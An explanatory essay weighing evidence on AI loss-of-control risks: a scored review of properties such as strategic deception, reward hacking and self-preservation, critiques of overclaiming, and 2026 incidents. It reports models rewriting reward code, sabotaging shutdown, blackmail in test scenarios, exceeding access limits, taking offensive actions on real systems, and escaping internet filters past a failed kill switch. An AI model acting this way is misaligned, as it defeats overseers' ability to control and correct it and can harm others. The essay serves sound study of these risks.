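| Property | Assessments for and against | Verdict | Stricter scoring | More generous scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (planning and acting without supervision) | 3 for, 0 against | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication (making and maintaining copies of itself) | 1 for, 1 against | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
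| Goal misgeneralisation (learning a goal that fits the training but not later use) | 1 for, 0 against | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 for, 0 against | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how its makers score it) | 2 for, 0 against | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation (resisting shutdown) | 2 for, 0 against | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
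| Situational awareness (using knowledge of itself and its circumstances) | 3 for, 3 against | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception (misleading people to achieve some end) | 6 for, 1 against | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

The evidence is broadest for strategic deception. In several experiments, models misled the people overseeing them or behaved differently when they seemed to be unmonitored, though usually after strong prompting.

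In an experiment on reward hacking, Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat at. Some models then rewrote the code that calculated their reward, although nobody had trained them to do this. It happened in fewer than 1% of trials, but further training did not eliminate it.

Lynch and colleagues tested 16 models for self-preservation by giving them scenarios in which they faced shutdown and could protect their goal by doing something harmful. Models often did so, but the scenarios offered no harmless way to protect the goal, which makes it hard to tell self-preservation from ordinary problem-solving. Anthropic, which published the experiment, has since reported substantial progress in reducing misaligned behaviour in its blackmail scenario.

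Situational awareness is the only property for which the evidence leans against existing models having it. The assessments are evenly split, but the best of the 19 studies, by Phuong and colleagues, found that models failed its tests. The studies that did find situational awareness could not rule out that models had memorised material about themselves or about well-known tests.

Uuk and colleagues judge loss of control to be "weakly plausible" overall. The most consistent weakness is external validity, on which 24 of the 25 assessments scored "caution" and the other scored "insufficient". Responsible researchers may never be able to do better for the most dangerous properties, because testing realistically whether a system can spread across the internet, for example, would require letting it try.

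### A grade for evidence

"Weakly plausible" describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. Evidence can be excellent when the risk is small, as it was for the asteroid 2024 YR4, and the evidence about AI could be poor even if the true risk were 50%. Uuk and colleagues say the phrase does not mean the risk is unlikely.

Weak evidence should change a person's confidence only slightly. Suppose models would behave this way in artificial tests 90% of the time if loss of control were a genuine danger, and 60% of the time if it were not. Someone who was 5% confident that the danger was genuine should become about 7% confident after seeing this behavior.

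For their overall judgement, Uuk and colleagues summarise the strongest of the eight verdicts instead of combining them all, because nobody has a tested model of how the properties work together. That seems slightly generous. If a loss of control required all eight properties, the weakest verdicts would matter most, and those are "weakly implausible" for situational awareness and "speculative" for replication. But a dangerous system might not need all eight. For example, a system that already ran a country's power stations might not need to copy itself.

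The labels are also coarse. Strategic deception and goal misgeneralisation are both labelled "weakly plausible", although the first has seven assessments and the second has only one. Uuk and colleagues suspect that this single study may have observed inconsistent behaviour rather than goal misgeneralisation.

The studies cover models released up to mid-2025. Uuk and colleagues stopped searching for studies in August 2025, so they missed the June 2026 finding that AI out-persuaded debate champions. Newer models may have more of these properties, or better safeguards against them. The assessment also leaves out cases in which people gradually hand over control without any system resisting them.

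Several of the authors, including all three who did the scoring, work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger controls on advanced AI. That gives them a reason to take the danger seriously. They also prioritized influential studies, which are more likely to report striking results. Both biases would tend to overstate the evidence, yet the verdict is modest. Critics could fairly reply that "weakly plausible, so more research is needed" is also a convenient conclusion for such an institute.

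All three scorers agreed on 45 of the 75 scores, and two of the three agreed on another 29. They could all see AI models' assessments of the studies, so their scores were less independent than this agreement suggests. Because the method is public, anyone who distrusts the scorers can score the same 19 studies and compare the results.

### What the behaviour means

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues at ETH Zurich (2026) criticise this kind of experiment more directly in *Position*. They examine research that describes AI failures in human terms, such as deception, scheming and self-preservation, and argue that the conclusions of many studies go further than their evidence supports. They consider the research vital and are not hostile to AI safety work; one of them holds a fellowship from the Future of Life Institute.

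One of their examples is an experiment in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism despite instructions to allow the shutdown. Schlatter and colleagues, who ran it, described this as self-preservation. Rajamanoharan and Nanda then found that much of the behaviour came from ambiguous instructions and an incentive to finish the task.

Gupta and colleagues also ran three tests of their own. Two concern "emergent misalignment", in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts to misbehave more widely.

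1. They took answers that models had already given and scored them again, using different AI judges and slightly different cut-offs. The share of misaligned answers ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, although the answers were the same.
2. They trained a model on harmless but unusual material, such as unpopular tastes in art. Nearly 6% of its coherent answers then counted as misaligned. Some of the misbehaviour in other studies may therefore come from unfamiliar training material and not from its harmful content.
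3. They tried out detectors that are supposed to recognise deception from a model's internal activity. The detectors often raised false alarms when a model was being sarcastic, translating someone else's lie or reciting an actor's lines.

Distinguishing three levels of evidence can help prevent overclaiming. *Behavioural* evidence shows that a model does something under stated conditions. *Functional* evidence shows that the behaviour has a real effect, for example that people end up believing something false. *Causal* evidence shows why the behaviour happens, which requires researchers to change the suspected cause and see whether the behaviour changes too. Many studies offer behavioural evidence, but readers often take words like "scheming" as a claim about causes.

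Uuk and colleagues share much of this concern. Both groups cite a comparison with 1970s experiments in which researchers taught apes to use signs and credited the apes with more human-like understanding than the results supported.

Why a model blocks a shutdown matters for predicting what it will do next, even though a machine that kills people through a misunderstanding is as deadly as one that means to. If its instructions were unclear, clearer ones should solve the problem, but if it has a stable goal of staying switched on, it may find another way to do so when people try to correct it. Extinction would require a system to overcome many attempts to stop it, so evidence of persistent goals would be much more worrying than evidence of confusion.

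Others object that companies and governments have often used demands for better evidence to delay action, as they did with tobacco and fossil fuels long after the harm was clear. Gupta and colleagues reply that behavioural evidence is already enough to justify monitoring, outside evaluation and incident reporting. They ask only that researchers not describe uncertain evidence as settled.

### The incidents of 2026

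In the second half of 2026, AI companies reported several cases in which their systems took unintended actions on real networks. Because no experimenter was trying to provoke the behaviour, these cases avoid some of the problems with artificial scenarios. But they don't show how often such behaviour occurs, since the companies choose what to look for and what to publish.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which Claude used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got around limits on the data it could access. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

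Anthropic considered them much less severe than incidents it had reported in July and September, in which Claude took offensive actions against real systems during cybersecurity exercises. To find out whether the model, Claude Mythos 5, had simply believed it was in a simulation, Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real. The model acknowledged a greater possibility of real-world harm and still took offensive actions. But Claude never pursued anything beyond the exercise, coordinated with other AI agents or tried to hide what it had done, and in some cases it tried to stop.

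These incidents are good evidence that current systems can overstep their limits in the real world while working on an assigned task. They are not evidence of an AI with the goal of killing people, which is one of the RAND researchers' four conditions for extinction. The lack of such evidence is less reassuring if extinction could happen as a side effect of some other goal, as MIRI fears. But a system that keeps to its assigned exercise and leaves visible traces of what it did is far from being able to defeat every attempt to stop it.

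OpenAI had a more serious containment failure. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that on 20 September a research model found a gap in the filters meant to keep it off the internet, and that a kill switch failed. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models until 1 October. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, the company now trains such models without live internet access and can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

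Two safeguards at a leading developer therefore failed in the same incident. But people noticed, stopped the work for eleven days and changed the system, so the failure did not spread. Reaching the internet is also much easier than continuing to run there, which would require the model to copy itself, pay for computers and avoid people looking for it.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which a panel of experts wrote for governments, judged that existing systems could not cause humanity to lose control. The autumn's incidents are consistent with that judgement, because in each case the systems got past particular restrictions but people could still stop them. However, the report came out early in the year, and the models have improved since then. Its judgement also covers only loss of control, not the risk that a person uses AI to design a disease.

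More facts of this kind may not bring the two sides together. Koçak and colleagues compared 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk from guests on the podcast they studied. The two conclusions were incompatible in 82% of the pairs they examined, compared with 37% for conclusions about jobs. The two sides disagreed about what will happen and what causes what, but rarely about current facts.

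An optimist can therefore regard the 2026 incidents as ordinary faults that engineers found and fixed, while a pessimist regards them as early signs of what stronger systems will do. If the optimist is right and engineers are fixing faults faster than new abilities create them, such incidents should become less serious and less frequent per hour of operation over the next few generations of models. To check this, outsiders would need to know how many incidents the companies had found and how many hours of use and testing they had monitored.
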